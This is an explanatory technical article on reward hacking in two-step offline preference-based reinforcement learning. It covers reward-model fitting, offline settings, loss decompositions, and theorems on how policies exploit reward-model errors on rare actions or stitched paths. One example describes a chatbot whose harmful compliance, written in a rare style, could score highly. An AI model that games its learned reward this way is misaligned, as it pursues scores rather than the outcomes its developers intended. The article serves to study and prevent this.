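# Reward hacking and out-of-distribution actions in two-step offline preference-based reinforcement learning

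## The two-step pipeline and what "offline" means in it

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from comparisons. A person looks at two recordings of behaviour and marks the better one, and a learning algorithm uses many such marks to work out how to behave. The approach suits tasks for which nobody can write down a good numerical score. Its most common form is the *two-step pipeline*. An engineer first fits a *reward model*, a function that assigns numbers to behaviour, to a fixed set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches by trial and error for behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

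The reward model estimates the *true reward*, the reward that generated the preferences, and is reliable only near the behaviour that people compared. The search in step two is not limited to that behaviour, so it can reach *out-of-distribution actions*, which appear rarely or never in the recordings, and find high scores there that don't reflect the true reward. When a policy's learned reward keeps rising while its true reward stalls or falls, this is called *reward hacking* or reward over-optimisation. Some remedies confine the policy to actions like those in the recordings. Judging these remedies requires a fairly exact description of the pipeline, including what the learner may do in step two, because "offline" covers two quite different situations.

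### A walking robot

The terms in this section can all be defined using Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* documentation, the robot's *state* consists of 17 numbers, eight for the torso's height and tilt and the joint angles, and nine for velocities. An *action* is a set of six torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1. The *transition* is the physics, which turns a state and an action into the state 0.008 seconds later. A *policy* gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, but ends early if the torso drops too low, rises too high or tilts by more than one radian.

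The true reward at each step is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. A robot walking at 2 metres per second therefore receives about 3 per step. In preference-based training the learner never gets this formula, but the experimenter can use it to generate the preference labels and, at the end, to grade the policy. When humans provide the labels, there is usually no such formula for grading the policy.

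### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard link between rewards and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to short clips of trajectories. Write $R(\tau)$ for the reward summed over the steps of clip $\tau$. The probability that a labeller prefers clip 1 is

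$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}.$$

Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose the rewards in two clips sum to 3 and 2. Since $e^3 \approx 20.09$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, a labeller who follows the formula prefers the better clip with probability 20.09 / 27.48, or about 0.73, and picks the worse clip roughly 27 times in 100.

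To fit the reward model, one adjusts it until its predicted probabilities match the labels. The cross-entropy loss does this by charging, for each comparison, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clip the labeller chose:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log P_{\hat r}(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}).$$

If the model assigns the two clips reward sums of 3 and 2, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, when the labeller chooses the first clip, and 1.31 when the labeller chooses the second. Training widens the gap between the sums after the first choice (with a gradient of magnitude 0.27) and narrows it after the second (with a gradient of magnitude 0.73). If 100 people label this pair and 73 choose the first clip, the gradients cancel and the gap stays at 1. The frequency of disagreement therefore determines the scale of the rewards, which the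 order of the clips alone would not.

The scale of the hidden reward therefore matters in experiments with artificial labels. On Walker2D's raw reward, a 20-step clip at 2 metres per second scores 20 points more than one at 1 metre per second, and the probability of a contrary label under the formula is about two in a billion. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 1 before drawing labels at random from the formula. For a 20-step clip, sums of 3 and 2 then correspond to average rewards of 0.15 and 0.10 per step. People also make mistakes on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 however large the gap.

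Preference labels do not determine the absolute level of reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that the likelihood depends only on differences in reward, so sums of 103 and 102 fit the labels exactly as well as 3 and 2. Adding a constant to every step's reward therefore does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length. It can affect step two, because a Walker2D episode may last a few dozen steps or a thousand. A positive constant gives the policy an incentive to stay upright, while a negative one gives it an incentive to fall over quickly. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to a mean of zero, and they also altered their robot tasks so that the environment itself would not reveal information about the goal.

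Each label for a pair of 20-step clips covers forty state-action pairs at once, and fitting the reward network requires dividing the credit among them. The fitted network also predicts rewards for state-action pairs unlike any in the clips, but it does so by extrapolation.

### The pipeline in order

The pipeline starts with recordings. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced them, often a mixture of several policies. Xu and colleagues used recordings from D4RL, a public collection of robot trajectories. For each dataset, they drew a million random pairs of 20-step clips and gave each pair one artificial label. At Walker2D's default speed, each clip covers 0.16 seconds of walking.

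Next, the engineer fits the reward model by minimising the cross-entropy loss. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the reward model, which they call a utility function, is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 64 units. For a chatbot, Liu and colleagues explain that developers usually replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that returns a single score.

The engineer can also train a *clone policy* on the same recordings, using supervised learning to imitate the recorded actions. Xu and colleagues' deterministic version minimises the distance between the torques it outputs and those in the data. Their stochastic version outputs a mean and a spread for each torque. The clone is an imperfect substitute for the behaviour policy, which is usually unavailable as a formula. If half the recordings show a hard lean on the left leg at some moment and half show one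 on the right, a clone that outputs one action may produce torques in between that no recording contains.

Last comes reinforcement learning. The policy, often starting as a copy of the clone, acts; the reward model scores each step; and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes small capped updates, shifts probability towards the actions that led to higher totals. The usual safeguard is a *KL penalty*:

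$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[\hat R(\tau)\big] - \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}}).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from the clone's, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty for moving. PRC, the method Xu and colleagues propose, replaces this penalty with a hard limit on which actions the policy may take.

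For chatbots the order differs slightly. Developers first fine-tune a model on written demonstrations, and the penalty uses this supervised model in place of the clone. Annotators then compare responses, which are typically model-generated. The penalty keeps the policy near the data behind the reward model only if those responses came from the supervised model or a similar source. *Rufus-Air*, a chatbot recipe from September 2026, uses a ready-made reward model from an open release, so the responses behind that reward model may not resemble those the new policy will write.

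### Why people train this way

Learning a reward model from human preferences was originally attractive because it needed little human feedback. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can watch. Christiano and colleagues needed human judgments on less than 1% of their agents' interactions, which took contractors between half an hour and five hours per task. The reward model provided the reward for the rest. People could also teach behaviour that they could recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip.

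Xu and colleagues give two further reasons. The pipeline is modular, so an engineer can use a well-tested method for each half. The reward model also defines the task compactly and can be reused for another policy. *Rufus-Air* relies on this reuse, but its developers left instruction-following and agentic prompts out of this stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints. Outside chatbots, *FLOORA* (2026) uses the pipeline for architectural layouts. Architects rank pairs of layouts, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from the rankings, and reinforcement learning then optimises against the frozen model and rules that a program can check.

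Information theory gives no obvious reason to train a reward model first. As Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons, and sampling from the policy afterwards adds none back. They prove that the two-step route ends at the same policy as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a one-step method that fits the policy straight to the comparisons, if the reward models and policies can express the same set of functions and the optimisation is exact. Yet the two-step route usually performs better in practice, and in early 2025 they found that almost all of the most capable language models used it. The hypothesis they found the least evidence against is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. The comparisons are then enough to learn a simple judge, and reinforcement learning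 has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple judge. That cautious claim seems about right for experiments that centre on one summarisation task.

Developers can skip the reward model when a program can check the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained with reinforcement learning only on prompts that have an automatic correctness check, and cites the noise in learned rewards as a reason to avoid them. The two-step pipeline is for the remaining tasks, where quality is a matter of judgment.

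### Two settings that share a name

Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy at the same time. They kept collecting human comparisons of clips of the agent's latest behaviour, so when the agent found a flaw in the reward model, new labels could correct it. They report that this online feedback kept the agent from exploiting such flaws. Offline methods lack this correction, and authors differ on what else "offline" rules out.

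In one usage of "offline", only the preferences are fixed. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines offline learning from human feedback as a setting where the learner has only preferences collected in advance. In this setting, called *open-environment* here, the agent may still act during step two. PRC fits this setting because its algorithm takes the environment as an input, and the journal version, *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), describes step two as "online reinforcement learning" on the learned reward. Most language-model training also fits. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends the token. Swamy and colleagues note that these transitions are deterministic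 and known, so a developer with a frozen set of comparisons can still sample as many new responses as available computing power allows.

The stricter usage comes from offline reinforcement learning, which *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) defines as learning from a dataset "collected a priori without further interactions with the environment". Its examples are medical records and driving logs, since trying out a half-trained policy on patients or in traffic is costly or dangerous. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues) applies this *logs-only* setting to preferences. Its method starts with a small set of labelled comparisons and a much larger set of recordings without rewards. It uses the reward model to label every recorded step with a reward, then runs a standard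 offline algorithm on the labelled recordings.

Some work is only partly offline. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) describes its problem as one without active interaction, but its first algorithm assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly, which for planning is as good as having a perfect simulator. The paper treats unknown transitions separately, and in that case the learner also has to estimate the transition probabilities from the logged data. *OPRIDE* uses "offline" even more loosely, since its recorded trajectories are fixed but the learner still has to query for preference labels, which the method aims to do with fewer queries.

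In the open-environment setting, a policy that tries an unusual torque gets the real consequence. The learner can measure the policy's learned reward to any precision by running the policy more often, so only the reward itself is uncertain. In the logs-only setting, the learner must also predict where the torque leads, and errors in those predictions mix with errors in the reward. Applying a result from one setting to the other therefore requires a separate argument.

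### Four parts of the loss

When a trained policy falls short, the shortfall can have several causes, and a remedy for one may aggravate another. An exact accounting helps. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total of true reward under policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the expected total of learned reward, both under the real transitions. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy of all, $\pi_A$ the best policy that the method allows (both judged by true reward), and $\pi_{\text{out}}$ the policy that training returns. Then

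$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{out}}) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_A)}_{\text{restriction cost}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_A) - \hat J(\pi_A)}_{\text{error on best allowed}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi_A) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{out}})}_{\text{optimisation error}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi_{\text{out}}) - J(\pi_{\text{out}})}_{\text{error on policy found}}.$$

The equation holds without assumptions because every intermediate quantity is added once and subtracted once. Two hypothetical training runs with the same reward model and the same restriction illustrate it. The best possible policy earns a true reward of 100. The best allowed policy has a true reward of 90 and a reward-model score of 85.

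| Part of the loss | Hacked run: learned 95, true 60 | Stuck run: learned 50, true 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction cost | 100 − 90 = 10 | 100 − 90 = 10 |
| Reward model's error on the best allowed policy | 90 − 85 = 5 | 90 − 85 = 5 |
| Optimisation error | 85 − 95 = −10 | 85 − 50 = 35 |
| Reward model's error on the policy found | 95 − 60 = 35 | 50 − 48 = 2 |
| Total loss in true reward | 40 | 52 |

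Reward hacking appears in the error on the policy found. The problem Xu and colleagues call the complexity of reinforcement learning appears in the optimisation error, because the search never reaches behaviour that the reward model would score highly. The stuck run shows no hacking but still ends up with the worse robot. In the hacked run, the optimisation error is negative because training found a policy that the reward model scores above the best allowed one. A perfect optimiser can never make the optimisation error positive, but the more learned reward it finds, the more the error on the policy found can grow.

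The learned reward contains an undetermined constant, so either error alone means little until a zero point is fixed. Adding 20 to every policy's learned total lowers the error on the best allowed policy by 20 and raises the error on the policy found by 20, leaving their sum unchanged. In their algorithm, Zhan and colleagues fix the zero point by subtracting the learned reward's average over a reference set of trajectories, and they recommend using the recorded ones. When the true and learned rewards each have their average over the recorded trajectories subtracted, the error on the policy found measures how far the reward model overstates that policy's improvement over the data.

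The closest precedent is a result by Jin and colleagues for offline learning with observed rewards. They split the learner's loss into an error on the optimal policy, an error on the learned policy and an optimisation error. There is no term for restricting the choice of policies, because their learner may choose any policy. They also explain why the first two errors behave so differently. The optimal policy does not depend on the data, so the estimation errors along its path have no tendency to favour it. Training selects the learned policy because its estimates are high, and where data are scarce, high estimates are often due to chance. In their simplest example, the learner picks the action with the highest average past reward, so it may choose a poor action that was tried only once and happened to get a high reward.

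Confining the policy to familiar actions increases the restriction error or leaves it unchanged. But it should reduce the error on the policy found, and Xu and colleagues expect it to reduce the optimisation error too, since there are fewer actions to search. A KL penalty typically adds no restriction error, because it allows every action to which the cloned policy gives some probability, however small. It adds to the optimisation error instead, because training deliberately gives up some of the learned reward.

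The parts also differ in who can measure them. In the open-environment setting, a learner can compute the learned reward of the policy it has found, but nothing else in the equation. An experimenter who knows the true reward can run the same policy, add up its true reward, and calculate the error on the policy found. The restriction cost and the error on the best allowed policy both depend on a policy that usually nobody has, so they can mostly only be bounded mathematically.

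## Mathematical results on how a well-fitted reward model misleads a policy

A reward model can predict every preference label correctly and still lead reinforcement learning to a bad policy. Mathematical results attribute this to two weaknesses in the data. First, some actions are so rare that even a huge error on them barely changes the average error. Second, preference labels compare whole clips, so errors on single steps can cancel out in every recorded clip but add up along an unrecorded path. Restricting the policy to actions that are common in the data helps with the first problem, but much less with the second.

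### What the labels leave open

Preference labels constrain only the differences between clips' total rewards. Suppose the true reward of a step is $r(s,a)$ and the reward model has learned $r(s,a) + g(s,a)$, where $g$ is its error. If the errors add up to the same total on every recorded clip, both reward functions predict the same probability for every comparison between those clips, so more labels on them can't show which function is correct.

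The undetermined constant is the simplest such error. A worse one arises when actions always occur together in the data. Suppose the recorded robots alternate their legs, so every clip has equally many left and right pushes, and each push is truly worth 1.5. A reward model that assigns 3 to each left push and 0 to each right push gets every clip's total right. The error matters only when a policy breaks this pattern. A robot that hops on its left leg would receive 3 per push from this reward model, regardless of hopping's true value.

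State-action pairs that appear in no clip are even less constrained, because the loss has no term for them. In a reward model that stored a separate table entry for every pair, training would leave those entries at their starting values. A neural network uses the same weights for all pairs, so fitting the recorded ones also changes its output on the others. If clips with higher torques tended to be preferred, the network may extend that trend to torques that would make the robot fall. The extrapolated value depends on the architecture and training procedure, and it can't be checked against the labels.

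### Why maximisation finds the overestimates

Jin and colleagues used the example of a poor action that happened to receive a high reward once to show that picking the action with the highest score favours overestimates. This effect grows with the number of candidate actions.

In a simple example, one familiar policy has a true value of 2, which the reward model scores exactly. Several unfamiliar policies have a true value of 0, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each unfamiliar policy has about a 2% chance of outscoring the good one. The chance that at least one does is 21% with 10 unfamiliar policies and 90% with 100. With 100, a search for the highest score therefore usually returns a worthless policy, even though the reward model is right on average about every policy. Scores that are too low don't offset the ones that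 are too high, because the search selects only the maximum.

In a real network, similar policies have similar errors, so a thousand slight variants of one gait don't count as a thousand independent draws. Even then, if each score is right on average, the expected highest score is at least as large as the highest true value. Cutting the number of unfamiliar candidates from 100 to 10 also helps a great deal in this example, a simple argument for restricting the policy.

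### Small average error, large regret

How accurate must a reward model be before it is safe to optimise? Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, answer this with a worst-case analysis. Their setting uses three quantities:

- $D(s,a)$ is the share of the training data that falls on each state-action pair.
- $\epsilon$ is the largest average error allowed. The error is the absolute difference between learned and true reward, averaged over $D$ and divided by the range of the true reward.
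- *Regret* is a policy's shortfall in true reward on a scale from 0, for the best policy, to 1, for the worst.

They call $D$ safe, for a given $\epsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, if every reward model with average error at most $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$. They assume the policy is optimal for the reward model. A single reward model that fails this condition makes $D$ unsafe, even if no real training run would produce it.

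The good news is that if the data give every state-action pair some positive probability, then some $\epsilon$ above zero makes $D$ safe. As Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper sets out, it is enough that

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)}{\max r - \min r} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay, and $J$ is the total discounted reward. A bound of this form could be looser by at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The bound depends on $\min D$, the share of the rarest state-action pair in the data. In any problem of realistic size, some pair almost never appears, so the required accuracy is unattainable.

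The bad news concerns a fixed $\epsilon$. Suppose some policy has regret of at least $L$, and all the state-action pairs it visits make up less than a share $\epsilon$ of the data. Then $D$ is unsafe. The proof constructs a reward model that is correct everywhere except on the bad policy's own state-action pairs, where it is far too high. Some invented numbers for a robot with one state and three actions show how this works:

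| Action | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Shuffle | 39.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lunge | 0.5% | 0 | 1.5 |

The average error is 0.005 × 1.5 = 0.0075, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. The policy that maximises the learned reward lunges every time and has a regret of 1, the worst possible. For lunging to look best, the reward model must raise lunging's score at least to that of striding, which produces an average error of at least 0.005. A tolerance below 0.005 therefore rules out this failure. The general formula guarantees safety only below about 0.0035, which is lower by a factor of exactly $\sqrt{2}$.

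Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that receives a harmful request. The training data may penalise answers that comply in ordinary prose, but the same answer could be written in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will be very rare in the data, so the reward model could give it a high score with almost no effect on the average error.

Better data collection does not always help. If at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies visit entirely separate sets of state-action pairs, every data distribution is unsafe. This is because the policies' shares of the data add up to at most 100%. With a tolerance of 0.01 and 100 such policies, at least one must have a share of 1% or less. Fluri and colleagues also found an exact test for safety without regularisation, which is a list of linear inequalities on $D$. In the robot example, the decisive inequality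 requires lunges to make up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the data. Writing down that inequality requires already knowing that lunging is bad, which is what the reward model was meant to learn.

### Does a KL penalty repair this?

Fluri and colleagues also prove versions of these results for training with a penalty, which developers usually use. If the data cover every state-action pair and the reference policy (here the clone) is not already optimal under the penalised true reward, a small enough $\epsilon$ guarantees a policy with lower regret than the clone. However, for any fixed penalty weight, data are unsafe if the worst policy's actions appear in them rarely enough. The threshold depends on the environment and the penalty.

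The three-action robot shows both sides. For a single decision, the policy that maximises learned reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\alpha$ has a known form:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\, e^{\hat r(a)/\alpha}.$$

If the clone chooses actions in the same proportions as the data, it earns an average true reward of 0.80. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the trained policy lunges 55% of the time and earns 0.45, which is worse than the clone. With $\alpha = 1$, it lunges 1% of the time and earns 0.85, slightly better than the clone.

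The stronger penalty fails if the bad action is rarer and its score higher. If lunges make up only 0.1% of the data, with shuffles making up the difference, and the reward model scores lunges 9.9, the policy lunges about 90% of the time even with $\alpha = 1$. The average error is 0.0099, still within tolerance. The penalty cannot prevent this in the worst case, because the score an action needs to overcome it grows only with the logarithm of the action's rarity, while the action's weight in the average error falls in proportion to its frequency.

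A score of 9.9 is almost ten times the range of the true reward, and the theorem does not show that such a score is likely. The analysis treats training as a black box, and Fluri's summary leaves open how far these worst cases explain the failures people observe. It calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are too immature for high-stakes use. That seems fair, because the theorems rule out a guarantee based on average error alone but do not estimate how often failures occur.

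A version of the result also covers the usual chatbot pipeline, which uses Bradley-Terry labels on responses from the reference model and a KL penalty towards that model. This pipeline is unsafe whenever every prompt has some low-reward response to which the reference model gives sufficiently small probability. A language model puts most of its probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses, so this condition is easy to meet.

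The negative results carry over to preferences over longer trajectories better than the positive ones do. Fluri and colleagues show that a small average error per step implies a small loss under many common training objectives, so a misleading reward model of the kind they construct also passes a check on preference loss. But a small preference loss does not imply small errors per step. The reward model that assigned 3 to left pushes and 0 to right pushes predicts every label perfectly, yet it is wrong by 1.5 at each push. A safety guarantee that assumes small errors per step is therefore of little use when the data constrain only the sum of rewards over a trajectory.

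### A wrong path made of recorded steps

Tu and colleagues give a small problem in which summed rewards mislead the learner even though no action is unfamiliar. An agent starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$, moves to $s_3$ or $s_4$, and ends in $s_5$ or $s_6$. The data contain four trajectories, and each return below is written as the rewards of the two moves in order. The reward for moving from $s_1$ to $s_4$ follows by subtraction from their totals.

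| Path | In the data? | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1 \to s_3 \to s_5$ | Yes | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| $s_1 \to s_4 \to s_6$ | Yes | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |
| $s_2 \to s_4 \to s_5$ | Yes | 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| $s_2 \to s_4 \to s_6$ | Yes | 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| $s_1 \to s_4 \to s_5$ | No | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 |

The learned rewards rank the four recorded trajectories correctly, so they agree with all four labels that Tu and colleagues list. Starting from $s_1$, the best choice is the recorded path through $s_3$, which has a true return of 4. A learner that maximises the learned reward instead goes through $s_4$ to $s_5$, a path with a predicted return of 4.5 but a true return of 3.

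Both moves on the wrong path are in the data, since one recording goes from $s_1$ to $s_4$ and another goes from $s_4$ to $s_5$. Joining pieces of different recordings is called *stitching*. It normally helps reinforcement learning by letting a policy do better than any single recording, but here it combines a slightly overrated move with a badly overrated one. If the four recordings are equally common, the behaviour policy goes from $s_1$ to $s_4$ half the time and from $s_4$ to $s_5$ a third of the time, so a rule that forbids only rare actions would allow both moves. Letting the agent try the path in the real environment wouldn't help either, because it already knows where each move leads and its only error is in the reward.

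More labels would help, however, because the reward model orders the trajectories correctly but gets the gaps between their returns wrong. For the paths $s_1 \to s_3 \to s_5$ and $s_1 \to s_4 \to s_6$, the true gap of 2 implies that labellers should prefer the better path 88% of the time, while the learned gap of 1 implies 73%. With enough repeated labels, the reward model would have to match all the gaps, which determine the return of the unrecorded path exactly: 2 + 4.5 − 3.5 = 3.

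With only one label per pair, the wrong rewards may even fit the data better than the true ones. The true rewards have a cross-entropy loss of 1.15 on the four labels, which falls to 0.65 if they are doubled. Doubling the mistaken learned rewards changes no decision and lowers their loss to 0.59. The failure in this toy problem therefore comes from having too few labels, and it disappears with enough of them.

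### Coverage of steps and coverage of trajectories

In other problems no number of labels is enough. Zhan and colleagues show this by comparing two measures of how well data cover a target policy, the policy that the learner hopes to match. Write $d^\pi$ for the target policy's visiting probabilities and $\mu$ for those of the data:

$$C_{\text{step}} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}.$$

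Per-step coverage, $C_{\text{step}}$, compares how often the target policy and the policy that generated the data visit each state-action pair at each time $h$. Per-trajectory coverage, $C_{\text{traj}}$, compares how often they produce each complete trajectory. Lower values mean better coverage.

Per-trajectory coverage can be exponentially larger than per-step coverage. Suppose the target policy always takes action $a$, and the behaviour policy takes it with probability $1/C$ at each step, independently. Per-step coverage is then $C$. A trajectory in the data matches the target's actions at all $H$ steps with probability $1/C^H$, so per-trajectory coverage is $C^H$. With $C = 2$ and clips of 20 steps, per-trajectory coverage is about one million. Zhan and colleagues state this exponential gap as a proposition, although the example in their proof makes per-trajectory coverage infinite.

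Good per-step coverage is usually enough for offline reinforcement learning when rewards are observed. Zhan and colleagues prove that it isn't enough for learning from preferences over trajectories, even when the true reward is a sum of step rewards. Their example has one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$, and only the last two steps matter. Half of the recorded trajectories end in $b, a$ and half in $a, b$. In one of two possible worlds, each $a$ in the last two steps earns 1 and each $b$ earns 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed.

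| Last two actions | In the data? | Return if $a$ is good | Return if $b$ is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, a$ | No | 2 | 0 |
| $a, b$ | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| $b, a$ | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| $b, b$ | No | 0 | 2 |

Every recorded trajectory has a return of 1 in both worlds, so the two trajectories in any comparison are equally likely to be preferred. The labels therefore contain no information about which world is real, however many are collected. Per-step coverage is 2, since each action appears half the time at each of the two steps.

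Any policy's expected returns in the two worlds add up to 2, while the best policy for each world earns 2 there. The amounts by which a policy falls short of the best return therefore also add up to 2, so in at least one world it falls short by 1 or more. Imitating the recordings earns 1 in either world, which is the highest return any policy can guarantee. If the learner wrongly settles on "$a$ is good", its policy earns 2 under the learned reward but 0 under the true reward. This is the largest gap possible here, and it occurs even though the reward model fits the preferences perfectly.

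The general theorem holds for any $C$ above 1 and any horizon of at least two steps. In the worst case, every learner's expected loss is at least a constant times the smaller of $C - 1$ and 1. The number of comparisons does not appear in this bound, so more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. If step rewards were visible, a single recording would be enough to show whether $a$ or $b$ had earned the point.

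A companion theorem covers data with finite per-trajectory coverage $C$ and rewards that may depend on the whole trajectory. The unavoidable loss is at least a constant times the smaller of $C - 1$ and $\sqrt{(C-1)/N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. Learning is possible, but halving the loss takes about four times as many comparisons, and the number needed rises in proportion to $C - 1$. When $C$ is exponential in the length of the trajectory, so is the number of comparisons needed. Zhan and colleagues nearly match the lower bound with an algorithm that plans for the least favourable reward consistent with the labels.

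### When per-step coverage is enough

Two later papers give more positive results. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that under standard coverage assumptions, learning from a trajectory's overall outcome is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the horizon. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) extends the approach to preferences and proves that a cautious algorithm can learn from logged comparisons with only per-step coverage of the best policy.

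The results do not contradict those of Zhan and colleagues, because Ren and Xie make a different assumption about the data. They require a single behaviour policy that is *Markov*, meaning that its choice depends on the current state and time but not on earlier actions. The hard example violates this because its state never changes, yet the last action is always the opposite of the one before. A Markov policy that chose each action half the time would also produce $a, a$ and $b, b$, each in a quarter of trajectories, and labellers' comparisons of those two would soon reveal which world was real.

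The key step is an inequality that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie introduced. Let $g$ be the reward model's error at each step. For Markov data,

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\right)^2 \le H\, C_{\text{step}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The right side contains the average squared error of the trajectory totals in the data, which training can make small. The left side is the squared error in the target policy's expected return. Errors at single steps can no longer cancel in every recorded trajectory, because the behaviour policy combines the same early actions with different later ones. For 20 steps and a per-step coverage of 2, the error on the target policy is at most $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3, times the typical error on the data. With per-trajectory coverage, the corresponding factor is $\sqrt{2^{20}} = 1{,}024$.

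Ren and Xie also measure how much more data a learner needs when it sees one numerical outcome per trajectory instead of a reward at every step. To come within $\delta$ of the best policy, it needs a number of trajectories that grows as $H^4/\delta^2$, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The known lower bound with step rewards grows as $H^3/\delta^2$. When the learner sees preferences instead, the number of trajectories has the same main dependence on horizon and coverage, but it is multiplied by constants that depend on the preference formula and may be large. When two returns are far apart, labellers almost always agree, so their labels give little information about the size of the gap. The theorem assumes that the learner's function classes can represent the true reward and the value functions that the algorithm computes.

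Real data can easily break the Markov assumption. Two policies produce the hard example if one always ends with $a, b$, the other always ends with $b, a$, and each makes half of the recordings. The mixture is not Markov even though each policy is, because the earlier action reveals which policy is acting. Robot datasets often mix several policies. The damage may be limited when a robot's posture and speed already show which policy is in control, because the current state then contains the relevant history.

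For language models the assumption holds automatically, because the state includes all the text so far, but it helps little. A model can reach a given state only by writing exactly that text, so at the last token per-step coverage is the same as per-trajectory coverage. If the data contain each token of a 20-token target response with probability one half, per-step coverage is already about a million.

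The other essential assumption is that rewards are summed over steps. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step succeeds, as in a proof, where one wrong step makes the whole invalid. They construct a family of such tasks in which the number of trajectories needed to learn from outcomes grows as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, even with deterministic transitions and a per-step coverage of at most 2. For 20 steps, their bound implies that a learner with fewer than about 262,000 trajectories has an expected loss above one eighth in the worst case, on a scale where success is worth 1. Learning from preferences generated from those outcomes can't do better, because a comparison contains no more information than the two outcomes behind it, and nearly every pair would consist of two failures.

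## Mathematical results on keeping the policy close to the data

Labels can't rule out every error in a reward model, so the learner needs a rule for behaviour that the data provide little information about. *Pessimism* refers to rules that discount or avoid such behaviour. A learner can judge each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels, penalise the policy for moving away from the clone, or forbid actions that the clone rarely takes. These rules differ most in how they treat an action that is rare in the data and has a high learned reward. The reward model may be wrong about the action, or the action may be the best one available, and there is often too little data to tell which.

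### Planning for the least favourable reward

FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, keeps every reward function that fits the labels reasonably well instead of trusting the best fit alone. It works as follows:

1. Find the reward function with the highest log-likelihood on the labels. This is the usual reward model.
2. Form a confidence set $\mathcal{R}$ of all candidate reward functions whose log-likelihood is within a slack $\zeta$ of that maximum.
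3. Choose the policy with the largest advantage over a reference, judging each policy by the least favourable function in the set:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{ref}}[r(\tau)] \Big).$$

Rewards are measured relative to the reference, usually the recorded trajectories. Without it, the minimum could come from a reward function that scores every trajectory low, and a low score from that function is no evidence against the policy.

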